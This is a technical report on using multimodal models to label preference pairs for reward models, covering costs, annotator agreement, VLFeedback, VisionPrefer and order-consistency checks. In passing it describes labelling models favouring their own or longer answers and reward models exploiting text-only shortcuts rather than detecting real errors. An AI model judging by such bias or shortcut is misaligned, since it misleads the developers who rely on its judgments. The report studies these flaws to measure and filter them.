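# Preference labels from multimodal models: consistency filtering and reliability as a substitute for human annotation

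## Preference labels, reward models and human annotators

A reward model is a neural network trained to score the outputs of an AI system, giving higher scores to outputs people prefer. Developers use reward models to train systems that read or generate images, video and audio, or to select among those systems' outputs. They train the reward model on many comparisons, each recording which of two outputs is better. Paid workers used to make most of these comparisons, but human labeling is slow and expensive, so developers now get many of them from strong multimodal models, which take in images, video or audio as well as text.

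A preference pair is two candidate outputs for the same prompt, and a preference label records which one is better. A synthetic label is a preference label that a model gives and developers train on as though a person had given it. The model that gives it is the labelling model.

*Multimodal RewardBench* (2025), by Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad, includes a pair of captions for a photograph of carrots, written in response to a request for as descriptive a caption as possible. The first notes that the carrots lie mostly diagonally across the frame, that the focus is soft and the background dark, and that a sprig of green shows near the top. The second describes colours and textures more loosely and ends by calling the picture visually appealing. The annotators preferred the first caption. They had also judged the two captions to be both correct or both incorrect, so the preference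 label here reflects quality beyond correctness.

In image generation, the prompt is text and the outputs are pictures. One prompt in *ImageReward* (2023), by Xu, Liu and colleagues, describes mountains with some forests, a small lake in the centre, fog and sun rays. Running a generator twice on this prompt with different random seeds produces two different landscapes, and the label marks the better one. To collect these labels, Xu and colleagues had annotators rate each picture for its match with the prompt, its fidelity and its harmlessness, then rank the four to nine pictures for each prompt from best to worst. A ranking of nine pictures without ties yields 36 pairs.

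People interpret rating scales differently, which is a reason to have them compare pairs of outputs instead of scoring each one. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) compares the two methods in a study of expert aesthetic judgment. When annotators scored items one at a time from 1 to 5, their personal averages ranged from 2.30 to 3.65, and their share of extreme scores ranged from 10% to 81%. Pairwise comparison gave rankings closer to the group's consensus, with rank correlations of 0.78 to 0.92, compared with 0.71 to 0.87 for ratings.

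### From pairs to scores

Most reward models rest on a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. With r(A) for the score of output A, the Bradley-Terry model is

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a lead of one point gives 0.73, and a lead of three points gives 0.95. The prediction depends only on the difference between scores, so adding ten points to every output for one prompt changes no prediction. A score of 0.8 can therefore mean different things for different prompts, as *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) points out.

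To train the network, developers have it score both outputs in each pair and adjust its weights to reduce

loss = −log sigmoid(r(preferred) − r(rejected)),

averaged over all pairs. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, used this loss for summaries of Reddit posts, and Xu and colleagues used it with pictures in place of summaries. Ma, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *HPSv3*, a later reward model for pictures, changed one thing: their network gives each output a mean and a spread instead of a single number, to soften the effect of pairs on which the annotators were unsure or wrong.

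The loss does not depend on who gave the label or whether it is right. Suppose the network already scores A two points above B. A label for A gives a loss of 0.13 and hardly changes the scores, while a label for B gives a loss of 2.13 and a gradient on the gap about seven times as large. So when the network already ranks a pair correctly, a wrong label changes the scores more than a right one would.

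In principle, the scores can also reflect disagreement among labellers. If 72 of 100 labellers pick A over B and all 100 labels go into training, the loss is smallest when A scores log(0.72/0.28), or 0.94 points, higher than B. This works less well in practice. When Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained text-only reward models on such data in *Diverging Preferences*, the predicted gaps were similar for pairs that had split the annotators and pairs with high agreement, even when training used every individual label.

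Developers then use the scores either in reinforcement learning, which adjusts a generating model so that its outputs score higher, or in best-of-n selection, which draws n outputs and keeps the one with the highest score (Xu and colleagues picked the best of 64 pictures this way). Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, skips the separate reward model and trains the generating model on the pairs themselves. Its loss, as Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) set it out in *Human or Synthetic?*, has the same shape:

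loss = −log sigmoid(β × [log(p(preferred) / p₀(preferred)) − log(p(rejected) / p₀(rejected))]).

Here p is the probability that the model in training gives to an output, p₀ is the probability under a frozen copy from before the training, and β controls how far the model may move from that copy. The log-ratio replaces the score. DPO trains the generating model directly on the labels, including any errors in them.

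### How people label, and what it costs

Getting good human labels takes a lot of management. Stiennon and colleagues, whose work was text-only, compared many summaries themselves and discussed their disagreements before writing the labelling instructions. New labellers went through paid training on a shared set and stayed only if they met a threshold for speed and agreement with the researchers. Before comparing two summaries, labellers wrote down what each seemed to mean without seeing the original post, which exposed ambiguities that a reader of the post would miss. Most comparisons went to a single labeller, but 10 to 20% of each person's questions came from a common pool so the researchers could track agreement.

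Human labels have shortcuts and biases of their own. OpenAI took care over its 2020 labels because labellers in an earlier project wanted to work as quickly as possible, and could do so by choosing whichever summary copied from the source, according to OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT-2*. For the 2020 project, the company hired about 80 contractors and paid them by the hour, according to its *Learning to summarize with human feedback*. Even then, the labellers tended to prefer longer summaries, and the trained models drifted to the longest length allowed.

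Researchers sometimes filter human labels for agreement, as they do synthetic ones. Ma and colleagues had 20 professional artists label 600 image pairs, and admitted only annotators who labeled at least 16 of 20 pairs from that set correctly. Between 9 and 19 people then judged each pair in the main collection, and the researchers trained on the pairs with an inter-annotator confidence above 95%.

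Prices vary widely with the worker and the task:

| Source | Kind of label | Reported cost or pace |
|---|---|---|
| Banerjee and colleagues | Text, crowdworkers | $1.30–1.55 per pair (estimate) |
| Banerjee and colleagues | Text, synthetic (Qwen-3-32B, 2026) | $0.01–0.02 per pair, including generation of the text |
| Xu and colleagues | Pictures, trained annotators | 136,892 pairs in two months |
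| Yasunaga and colleagues | Image and text, subject experts | $250 per hour, three people per item |

*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a text-only project, had lower human annotation costs of $0.10 to $0.70 per pair. Its team of fewer than 20 annotators spent between ten seconds and five minutes on each pair and produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week. At that pace, a million pairs would take nearly eight years. At the high end, an expert paid $250 an hour who needs five minutes for a judgment costs about $21, and three such experts cost about $63. By Banerjee and colleagues' estimate, a human-labelled pair costs roughly 70 to 130 times as much as a synthetic one, though the estimate is based on one older crowdwork project and counts only the annotators' labour.

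### Why careful people disagree

The agreement rate is the share of pairs on which two labellers pick the same output. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) reports rates of 63 to 73% across three well-known text datasets. Xu and colleagues measured agreement on generated images and found 65% between annotators and 71% between researchers.

Some of this disagreement is error. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) calls disagreement "noise" when it comes from lapses of attention or unclear guidelines, and "signal" when it comes from the task itself. Better instructions reduce noise. In pilot rounds for *Multimodal RewardBench*, some annotators marked answers down over details that could not be determined from the image, such as whether a liquid on a garage floor was water or oil. After Yasunaga and colleagues told them to consider only major errors and omissions, the rate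 at which all three annotators agreed on whether an answer was correct rose from 0.61 to 0.75.

Discussion also increases agreement. Researchers in the summarization project agreed with each other on about 65% of the hardest comparisons and 80% of the easiest, but on about 95% of those they had discussed. Each may have noticed things the other had missed, or one may simply have persuaded the other. The figures do not distinguish between these explanations.

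Much of the remaining disagreement between annotators is a matter of taste. Zhang and colleagues examined the individual labels in two text-only datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, and sorted cases of disagreement by cause, allowing several causes per case. The most common cause was the length of the answers, at 38% of cases in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2. For example, one prompt asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, and the two answers were 356 and 53 words long. Unclear prompts contributed to 20% and 22% of cases, and errors in the outputs, which annotators can miss or weigh differently, contributed to 14% and 24%.

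Preference labels also depend on who does the labelling. For MultiPref, two crowdworkers and two screened experts judged each of 10,461 comparisons on a five-point scale. Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, found that the two experts disagreed with each other on half of the items. On the 2,885 items where the experts agreed with each other and the crowdworkers did too, the two groups still chose opposite winners 9.2% of the time. Individual mistakes do not explain this well, and Jha treats the figure as a lower bound because unanimous items are easier.

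The medium itself affects people's preferences. Broukhim and Weibel (2026), in *Same Words, Different Judgments*, had people judge the same content as text and as audio for 100 prompts. Pooled ratings within either medium became reasonably reliable with about nine raters, but preferences in one medium matched those in the other hardly better than chance. This is a reason for caution when using evidence from text because evidence on images or sound is missing.

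Discarding contested labels doesn't necessarily help either. Stiennon and colleagues found that their reward model learned less from low-confidence labels than from confident ones, but that keeping the low-confidence labels was still better than dropping them. In *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Gooding (2023) found that reward models for summaries were more accurate when trained on data that included a range of annotator agreement.

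### Correcting agreement for chance

Two people who toss coins will agree on half of all pairs. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

With 76% agreement and 50% expected by chance, kappa is (0.76 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.52, about halfway from chance to perfect agreement. For a given agreement rate, kappa depends heavily on the number of options. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), the researchers agreed on about 60% of choices among four texts, where guessing gives 25%, so kappa is 0.47. With only two options, 60% agreement would give a kappa of 0.20.

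Chance agreement also depends on how lopsided the choices are. If both labellers pick the first output half the time, chance agreement is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5. If both pick it 82% of the time, chance agreement rises to about 0.7, which makes a high agreement rate less impressive. For example, in a 2026 text-only study by Banerjee and colleagues, two AI judges, gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3.8-27B, agreed on more helpfulness comparisons than two people did (84% versus 80%) but had a lower kappa (0.44 versus 0.58).

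Many studies use a weighted kappa, which treats a near miss on a graded scale as less serious than a reversal, so its values are not directly comparable with those of unweighted kappa. Zhang and colleagues report weighted kappas of 0.27 for MultiPref and 0.39 for HelpSteer2. *Prototypicality Bias Reveals Blindspots in Multimodal Evaluation Metrics* (2026) reports an average kappa of 0.68 among people judging which of two images better matched a prompt, on pairs built so that one image was semantically correct. People agree more when the question has a correct answer. Kappa does not measure whether the answer they agree on is right, and two labellers who always make the same mistakes score 1.

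### Labels from models

AI labelling began with text. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Bai and colleagues at Anthropic had a language model compare responses against written principles and used its choices in place of human labels for harmlessness. Studies in 2023 compared human and AI feedback. Lee and colleagues trained models on equal numbers of human and AI labels. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues compared the judgments of GPT-4 and other models with human judgments, which they called the gold standard but "exceptionally slow and costly". Datasets such as VLFeedback extended AI labelling to models that read images.

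Whether a model can replace human annotators depends on which annotators it would replace. In the summarization project, a single labeller agreed with the researchers 72% of the time and the majority vote of three labellers agreed 77% of the time, so a model that labels as well as one hired worker might still do worse than three. A model that matches crowdworkers may not match experts. Because the loss treats all labels alike, the reward model will also learn the labelling model's consistent errors.

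## How a multimodal model labels a large set of pairs

To build a synthetic preference corpus, developers collect prompts, sample several outputs for each, and ask the labelling model to judge them. They then convert its answers into preference pairs and drop the ties. An early example, *VLFeedback* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2024), used GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that reads images as well as text, to judge other models' answers to questions about pictures. Another, *Multimodal Large Language Model is a Human-Aligned Annotator for Text-to-Image Generation* (Wu, Huang and Wei, 2024), used the same model to judge generated pictures and called the resulting corpus VisionPrefer.

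### Prompts and candidates

Li and colleagues drew 82,385 instructions, covering about 67,000 images, from ten existing datasets. The images include everyday photographs, documents and medical scans. About half of the instructions come from two datasets, LLaVA and SVIT. ChatGPT or GPT-4 wrote those instructions from text descriptions, without access to the images.

The mix of prompts affects what a model can learn from the labels. Only 2,127 of the instructions were red-teaming prompts, which try to provoke harmful answers. Training on the whole corpus did not significantly change safety scores, but training on the red-teaming part alone raised the average score on a safety benchmark from 5.71 to 7.19.

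For pictures, Wu and colleagues started from DiffusionDB, which they used as a source of 1.5 million prompts that users had typed into an image generator. These prompts are repetitive. About 15% name the artist Greg Rutkowski, and 28.5% contain "artstation", the name of an art website. The researchers used GPT-4 to rewrite prompts as single plain sentences. For example, it turned a string of style words about a gorilla skull into "Neon gorilla skull in a cyberpunk style." They then removed unsafe prompts and combined the rewritten and original ones into a set of 179,000.

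To generate candidate responses, Li and colleagues drew at least four models at random for each instruction from a pool of 12. GPT-4V, which was in the pool and also did the labelling, averaged 4.70 out of 5, while the weakest model averaged 2.35. Wu and colleagues generated four pictures per prompt with models drawn from a pool of four. They also varied the guidance scale, which controls how strongly the prompt steers the picture.

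Mixing strong and weak models adds variety and makes many of the pairs easy to label. In use, a reward model often has to rank several outputs of one generator, which is harder. A corpus from a pool of very uneven models probably has fewer hard pairs, meaning pairs whose two outputs are close in quality.

### One output, two outputs or a list

Developers can ask the labelling model to score one output at a time, to compare two, or to score a whole list. The number of queries grows differently with the number of outputs per prompt, k:

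| Format | Queries per prompt | With four outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Score one output at a time | k | 4 |
| Compare two outputs | k(k − 1)/2 | 6 |
| Score the whole list | 1 | 1 |

Asking about each aspect of quality separately multiplies these numbers by the number of aspects. Showing each pair in both orders, to check whether the order changes the answer, doubles the number of comparisons.

The query formats also differ in how many pictures they send to the model. If the outputs are four pictures, comparing every pair sends each picture three times, for a total of 12, while judging them one at a time or all together sends four. If the outputs are four answers about one picture, every query must include that picture, so it is sent six times when comparing pairs, four times when judging answers one at a time, and once when judging them all together.

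Scoring all the outputs in one list takes the fewest queries, but each output's score can depend on its neighbours and its position. Scoring outputs one at a time avoids both problems, and adding another output later takes only one more query, but a five-point scale produces many ties. Comparing outputs in pairs forces a finer judgment but can produce cycles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

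Wu and colleagues tested two ways of asking GPT-4 Vision about pictures that people had already compared, using 1,000 samples from ImageRewardDB (the human labels behind ImageReward) and 500 from HPD, another human preference dataset. In one, the model scored each picture on a given aspect, and in the other, it picked the better picture or marked the two as equal. The scores matched the human choices more often on both datasets. For human annotators, however, the evidence in the previous section suggested that comparisons are more consistent than ratings. The test covers one model from 2023, so it is weak evidence for choosing a format today. Some later datasets include both formats. For example, LLaVA-Critic-113k, which Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) used as training data in *Skywork-VL Reward*, contains single scores and pairwise rankings from GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model.

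### What the queries cost

To save money, Li and colleagues use a single query to have four responses rated from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, faithfulness to the image and ethics, with a written reason for each rating. They report a cost of $0.0003 per rating. The twelve ratings for each instruction therefore cost about $0.004, and labelling the whole corpus would cost around $330.

Their comparison with human labelling is less clear. In the text they put the cost at about 1/45 of the human cost, but their table of datasets lists $0.50 per sample for a human-labelled corpus, which is 125 times the model's $0.004. They don't explain the difference. Neither ratio includes the cost of generating the responses.

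Wu and colleagues asked the model about one aspect at a time, showing it all four pictures in each query. The aspects were prompt-following, aesthetics, fidelity (whether objects have the right shape, such as hands with five fingers) and harmlessness. That makes four queries per prompt, or about 716,000 for 179,000 prompts. But they report using two API connections for about 15 days, each handling about 10,000 requests a day. That is about 300,000 queries, enough for 75,000 prompts, so at least one of the reported figures must be wrong. At that rate, 716,000 queries would have taken about five weeks.

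### From scores to pairs

Li and colleagues averaged the three ratings for each response, paired up the responses to each instruction, and labelled the response with the higher average in each pair as preferred. They discarded ties. Four responses make six pairs, so 82,385 instructions could give at least 494,000. The corpus has 399,400, so roughly a fifth of the possible pairs are missing, presumably because of ties. Ties are common because three whole-number ratings from 1 to 5 can produce only 13 different averages.

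Dropping ties is convenient because the Bradley-Terry formula has no outcome for "equally good". Wang and colleagues also discarded pairs labeled "equal quality" or labeled with low confidence, arguing that such pairs make the training signal ambiguous. But this filtering removes hard pairs first, so the reward model is trained on few of them and on no examples of two outputs that deserve the same score.

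Averaging can also hide why a label is wrong. In one VLFeedback pair, the question is whether there is an analog clock with a white frame on the wall. One response says there isn't, and GPT-4V gave it 5 for helpfulness, ethics and faithfulness. The other correctly places the clock on the right side of the image, but GPT-4V missed the clock and gave this response 5 for helpfulness and ethics and 1 for faithfulness, an average of 3.67. All the human annotators disagreed with the label. This single misreading of the image produced a wrong label with a wide margin, so the mistake can't be detected from the margin.

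The helpfulness ratings in this example are also odd, because two contradictory answers both got full marks. In another pair, about cows in a barn, GPT-4V lowered one response's helpfulness rating to 1 because it judged the mention of a calf to be a mistake. It preferred a long, rambling description that, according to the annotators, included invented ear tags. Li and colleagues take these examples as a sign that GPT-4V may apply inconsistent criteria for helpfulness. The three ratings that are averaged are therefore not always separate judgments.

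### VLFeedback and Silkie

*Silkie* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2023) released the first version of the corpus in December 2023, with 80,258 instructions. Three annotators compared 100 pairs, and GPT-4V agreed with them 83.1% of the time on average. The researchers did not report how often the annotators agreed with each other, which made the 83.1% hard to interpret.

For the 2024 version they repeated the check with six volunteers in two groups, and measured human agreement as well:

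| Pairs checked (GPT-4V, 2024) | Two humans agree | Human and GPT-4V agree |
|---|---|---|
| 200 from the whole corpus | 76% | 76% |
| 200 from the red-teaming part | 69% | 71% |

On this evidence, replacing one volunteer with GPT-4V would change the agreement rate very little, although with a sample of 200 pairs, that estimate could be off by several points either way.

The researchers then used DPO to train Qwen-VL-Chat, an open model with about 7 billion parameters, on the corpus and called the result Silkie. Silkie beat the original model on all six general benchmarks they tried, including MathVista, which tests mathematics (42.5 versus 40.0), and MMHal-Bench, which tests hallucination (3.02 versus 2.89, where higher is better).

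A gain like this could occur even if GPT-4V simply favoured long answers or its own, in which case a simple rule might have done as well. Li and colleagues tested both possibilities. In "longest as best", the longest response in each set wins and a random shorter one loses. In "GPT-4V as best", GPT-4V's response always wins. They also fine-tuned the model directly on GPT-4V's answers, without preference pairs. The table gives the results on MME's perception tasks, which test recognition of objects, colours, printed text and the like, and on MM-Vet, which tests combinations of skills.

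| Training | MME perception | MM-Vet |
|---|---|---|
| None (original Qwen-VL-Chat) | 1439.1 | 45.7 |
| DPO, longest as best | 1333.5 | 46.8 |
| DPO, GPT-4V as best | 1210.0 | 45.9 |
| DPO, GPT-4V's labels (Silkie) | 1539.6 | 49.9 |
| Fine-tuning on GPT-4V's answers | 1582.5 | 50.7 |

Both rules did much worse than the labels, so the labels reflect more than an answer's length and authorship. The score for "GPT-4V as best" fell partly because the model learned to give detailed answers where MME requires a fixed format.

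The last row shows that copying GPT-4V's answers beat learning from its labels on both of these benchmarks. But copying lowered scores on two harder reasoning benchmarks, MathVista and MMMU, while Silkie raised them. The case for the labels therefore rests more on gains across many tasks than on the largest gain in any one.

The labels may also be biased despite these controls. GPT-4V rated its own responses at 4.70 on average, and the next best model's at 3.95. It may well have been the best model in the pool, but Li and colleagues acknowledge that it may also have favoured detailed answers and its own style. GPT-4V can therefore win too many comparisons even in a corpus that outperforms the "GPT-4V as best" rule.

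Corpus size also mattered. Training on less than a fifth of the pairs hardly changed performance, but going from a fifth to the whole corpus raised the MM-Vet score from 45.1 to 49.9, with no sign of levelling off. This supports using cheap labels from a model, since few teams could pay people to compare 400,000 pairs.

### VisionPrefer and VP-Score

VisionPrefer has 1.2 million preference choices, which made it the largest preference dataset for image generation when it came out. Wu and colleagues averaged the four aspect scores for each picture, ranked the pictures for each prompt, and trained a reward model called VP-Score on the rankings. They measured how often VP-Score picked the same picture as human labellers on three test sets, and compared it with reward models other teams had trained on human labels.

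| Reward model | Training labels | ImageRewardDB | HPD v2 | Pick-a-Pic | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VP-Score | 1.2M, GPT-4 Vision (2024) | 66.3% | 79.4% | 67.1% | 70.5% |
| HPS v2 | 798K, human | 65.7% | 83.3% | 67.4% | 71.3% |
| PickScore | 851K, human | 62.9% | 79.8% | 70.5% | 70.4% |
| ImageReward | 137K, human | 65.1% | 74.0% | 61.1% | 66.3% |

The averages are harmonic means, which give more weight to a model's weakest result than ordinary averages do. On this measure VP-Score comes second, less than a point behind HPS v2.

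The comparison is arguably a little unfair to VP-Score, because each of the other three models has a test set whose labels come from the same project as its training data. HPS v2 leads because of its results on HPD v2, the test set from its own project. On the other two sets, HPS v2 and VP-Score score almost the same.

The comparison favours VP-Score in one respect, because it had the most training data. ImageReward uses the same network design but was trained on about a ninth as many choices, and Wu and colleagues found that VP-Score became more accurate with more data. The four-point gap between the two models therefore combines the effects of the labeller, the amount of data, and differences in the prompts and pictures.

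A more direct test compared three models' labels with human labels on the same pairs. GPT-4 Vision matched the human choice on nearly 70% or more of pairs in both HPD and ImageRewardDB, ahead of Google's Gemini Pro Vision and the open model LLaVA 1.6-34B. People agree with each other on about 65% of pairs in ImageRewardDB and 78% in HPD, so GPT-4 Vision was around the human level on ImageRewardDB and may have been below it on HPD.

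Wu and colleagues also had the two other models label a similar amount of data through the same pipeline, and trained a reward model on each set of labels. The reward model trained on GPT-4 Vision's labels was the most accurate, followed by the one trained on Gemini's. Because the pipeline stayed fixed while the labeller changed, this is some of the better evidence in the study that better labels produce a more accurate reward model.

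They then used the reward models to tune an image generator, Stable Diffusion 1.5, and asked people to rank the pictures. The generator tuned with VP-Score won or tied more than half of its comparisons against each rival. That threshold is easy to meet, because two generators that each win 40% of comparisons and tie the remaining 20% both win or tie 60% of the time. Comparing each tuned generator with the untuned one is more informative. On three sets of prompts, the win rates for VP-Score and HPS v2 were 57 to 58%, within a quarter of a percentage point of each other.

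The largest difference was in safety. Given unsafe prompts, an automatic detector flagged 4.4% of the pictures from the generator tuned with VP-Score, compared with 21.1% for HPS v2. When Wu and colleagues retrained without the harmlessness scores, the rate rose to 20.2%. The gain came from including judgments of harmlessness, which human annotators can also provide, as they did for ImageReward.

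### The case for replacing annotators, and its gaps

Both teams concluded, for similar reasons, that a model could stand in for human annotators. GPT-4V agreed with people about as often as people agreed with each other. Models trained on its labels improved, and matched or nearly matched models trained on human labels. The labels were also far cheaper and faster to collect. This was a reasonable case for using synthetic labels when researchers could not afford a large human-labelled corpus.

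The evidence was weaker for treating GPT-4V's labels as equivalent to human ones. Neither team had people and GPT-4V label the same set of pairs and then trained two otherwise identical models on the results. Li and colleagues came closest when they compared 1,400 GPT-4V-labelled pairs from VLFeedback with 1,400 human-labelled pairs from a dataset called RLHF-V. The VLFeedback pairs brought wider improvements, and the RLHF-V pairs did more to reduce hallucination. But RLHF-V was built specifically to reduce hallucination, and its prompts and responses were different, so the comparison is little evidence of whether people or GPT-4V label better.

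The agreement checks were also too coarse to show where GPT-4V fails. The checkers were volunteers who knew the labelling guidelines. About a tenth of VLFeedback's instructions concern biomedical images, but the researchers did not report agreement on these separately, so a labelling model could do badly on them and still reach 76% agreement overall.

Neither corpus used a consistency filter, a rule that keeps a label only if repeated judgments of the same pair agree. In a side experiment, Wu and colleagues ran identical queries more than once and found that GPT-4 Vision became less accurate and less consistent as they raised the temperature, the setting that controls randomness in a model's output. Their instructions for three of the four aspects told the model that ratings have nothing to do with the order of the images. They did not report what happens when the images are swapped, so it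 is unclear whether the model followed that instruction.

### Giving the labelling model a reference answer

GPT-4V made a mistake on the clock because it had to work out the right answer from the picture before it could judge the responses. Developers can remove much of this difficulty by choosing prompts with known answers and giving those answers to the labelling model, which then only has to check whether a response matches.

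ByteDance used existing vision-language models to label preference data for Seed1.5-VL, a model it released in 2025 that reads images and video. It gathered prompts with clear correct answers and added format requirements, such as ending with "Final Answer:". It then sampled K responses per prompt and had the vision-language models check each one against the known answer and the required format. Correct responses in the right format ranked highest, followed by wrong responses in the right format, then wrong responses in the wrong format.

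If c of the K responses are correct and all K follow the format, the method gives c × (K − c) pairs. For example, three correct responses out of eight give 15 pairs. A prompt gives no pairs if every response is correct, as with very easy prompts, or if every response is wrong.

Checking only the final answer gives two correct responses the same score, even if one is much clearer, and misses bad reasoning that leads to the right answer. Many requests also have no single correct answer. For general visual tasks, ByteDance still had people compare responses on a five-point scale, with a reward model suggesting an initial ranking.

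Image captions fall in between, since a caption has no single correct wording but each statement in it is true or false. For these, ByteDance followed the FeedQuill method from *Painting with Words* (2025), which measures how many units of information a caption contains and what proportion of them are correct. Rewarding only the proportion would favour short, safe captions, and rewarding only the number would favour long ones full of guesses. FeedQuill trains a separate reward model for each measure and adds the two scores. With this training, the 13-billion-parameter model LLaVA-1.6 went from 2.95 to 3.76 on a hallucination benchmark.

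### Why inserted errors make poor pairs

Developers can make pairs with known labels even more cheaply by having a model insert a mistake into a good answer and labelling the original as preferred. No one has to judge the answers, and the label is almost certain to be right. ByteDance's team decided against this for Seed1.5-VL, citing several studies in which reward models trained on such pairs learned to recognise the editing instead of the error.

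In *The Devil Is in the Details*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on POVID, a dataset whose rejected answers are standard answers with hallucinated details added. The reward model was right on 100% of held-out POVID pairs, but on some pairs from other datasets its accuracy was only 47.8%, slightly worse than chance.

The researchers removed the images from both training and testing to find out what the model had learned, and accuracy on POVID was still 99.5%. A model cannot detect a false statement about a picture it has never seen, so it must have been using a text-only shortcut, a cue in the wording that predicts the label without the image. The details inserted into POVID's rejected answers often have nothing to do with the question, so irrelevant description predicts that an answer is the rejected one. After the researchers slightly reworded one such pair, the reward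 model no longer preferred the correct answer.

Answer length explains only a little of the text-only model's accuracy. The preferred answer is longer in just 31.5% of POVID pairs, so a reward model could exploit length by favoring shorter answers, but the text-only model's accuracy fell only slightly on a length-balanced subset.

When both outputs in a pair are ordinary model responses, as in VLFeedback, there are no traces of editing for a reward model to exploit. This reduces the problem of shortcuts but does not remove it. Li, Wen and colleagues found that a reward model trained on VLFeedback transferred better than one trained on POVID, but its accuracy still fell by 18.1 points on RLHF-V. On held-out VLFeedback pairs, it reached 85.4% without images and 87.1% with them. The results for the human-labelled RLHF-V were nearly the same, at 85.5% and 87.0%, so human labels do not prevent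 text-only shortcuts either.

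## Checks across orderings, prompts, samples and models

Some projects after VLFeedback and VisionPrefer filter their labels for consistency. They label the same pair several times, changing something that shouldn't affect the answer: the order of the outputs, the wording of the prompt, the random sample, the answer format or the labelling model.

| Check | Keep the label if | Fault it can reveal | Fault it misses | Queries per pair |
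|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversed order | the same output wins in both orders | picking by position | misreadings that don't depend on order | 2 |
| Reworded prompt or rubric | the same output wins under all m versions | dependence on wording or layout | faults common to every version | m |
| Repeated sampling | at least t of K identical queries give the same label | randomness | any steady bias, including position bias | K |
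| Two formats | the output with the higher separate score also wins the comparison | effects of the answer format | errors that occur in both formats | up to 3 |
| Several models | all M models pick the same output | errors peculiar to one model | errors the models share | M |

None of these checks removes a persistent error, a wrong label that the labelling model repeats under every variation of the question.

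The format check needs fewer queries per pair when a prompt has several outputs, because each score can be reused across pairs. Four outputs form six pairs, which take six comparisons and four scores, or 10 queries in total. Combining checks multiplies the number of queries. Judging each pair in two orders, with eight samples per order from each of two models, takes 32 queries per pair, which would come to about 12.8 million queries for a corpus the size of VLFeedback.

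### Reversing the order

Position bias is a tendency to pick an output because of where it appears in the prompt. Developers detect it by querying the labelling model twice about each pair, swapping the order of the outputs the second time. The label has order consistency if the same output wins both times. Models usually answer with a slot, such as "A" or "B", so the program has to match each slot to its output before comparing the two answers.

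```
for each pair (X, Y):
    first  = judge(prompt, slot A = X, slot B = Y)   # X, Y or tie
    second = judge(prompt, slot A = Y, slot B = X)   # X, Y or tie

    if first == second and first != tie:
        keep the pair, with that output as preferred
    else if first == tie and second == tie:
        record a stable tie (no winner)
    else:
        discard    # opposite winners, or a tie in one order only
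```

Keeping a label only if the model picks the same output in both orders removes every label that depends only on position. But a model that guesses at random on each query will still pick the same output twice for half of all pairs, and half of those labels will be wrong.

*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measures order consistency on text with SAGE, a test that needs no human labels. It has 650 questions with six answers each. In the easy version, six models of very different ability wrote the answers. In the hard version, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote all six, so the answers are closer in quality. A pair of answers counts as inconsistent if swapping their order changes the winner, or if the judging model calls a tie in only one order.

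*Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (Zarei, Chang and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on 1,200 pairs of news summaries matched for length. The models had to pick a winner in the main runs, so every inconsistency there is a full reversal. The study repeated the test with the article placed both before and after the summaries.

In older work on images, Chen, Du and colleagues (2024, *MJ-BENCH*) showed small open models pairs of generated pictures with the better picture first, then second. They report accuracy instead of reversals, but the difference in accuracy between the two orders is the minimum share of pairs on which a model's result changed. InternVL-Chat-V1.5 picked the picture that better matched the prompt 75.8% of the time when it came first and 34.8% when it came second, so its result must have changed on at least 41% of pairs.

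| Source and date | Labelling model | Pairs | Inconsistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues, December 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Text, sample of 1,120 | 25.3% |
| | Qwen3-4B | Same sample | 44.4% |
| | Llama3-8B | Same sample | 76.2% |
| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Text, easy / hard | 7.2% / 25.0% |
| | GPT-5-Chat | Text, easy / hard | 14.3% / 43.6% |
| Zarei and colleagues, November 2026 | GPT-OSS-120b | Summaries, article after / before | 23.7% / 25.2% |
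| | GPT-5-mini | Same | 48.6% / 27.1% |
| | DeepSeek-V3.1 | Same | 32.7% / 53.2% |
| Chen and colleagues, July 2024 | InternVL-Chat-V1.5 | Images | at least 41% |
| | Qwen-VL-Chat | Images | at least 42% |

The order of two outputs doesn't affect which is better, so if a model's preference reverses when they are swapped, at least one of its two answers is wrong. If a developer queries each pair only once, in random order, the expected share of wrong labels is at least half the reversal rate. A reversal rate of 24% therefore implies wrong labels on at least 12% of pairs, and a rate of 53% implies at least about 27%.

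Inconsistency is roughly three times as high on SAGE's hard pairs as on its easy ones, so an order filter removes hard pairs at a much higher rate. This would worsen any shortage of hard pairs in a corpus built from uneven generators.

People are inconsistent on these pairs too. Feng and colleagues had 20 graduate students judge a sample and found inconsistency of 14.5% on easy pairs and 33.2% on hard ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro appears more consistent, but the comparison favors it because the researchers gave the two orders to different people. The human figures therefore include ordinary disagreement between annotators as well as any effect of order.

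The figures for images are a poor guide to the models that developers would use today, and none of these three studies tested video. Text results may not carry over either. In *Hearing the Order*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) gave multiple-choice questions to models that accept audio and moved the correct answer between positions. Voxtral-Mini-3B tended to avoid option D when the options were written and to favour it when they were spoken. Across all models and tests, moving the correct answer changed accuracy by up to 24%.

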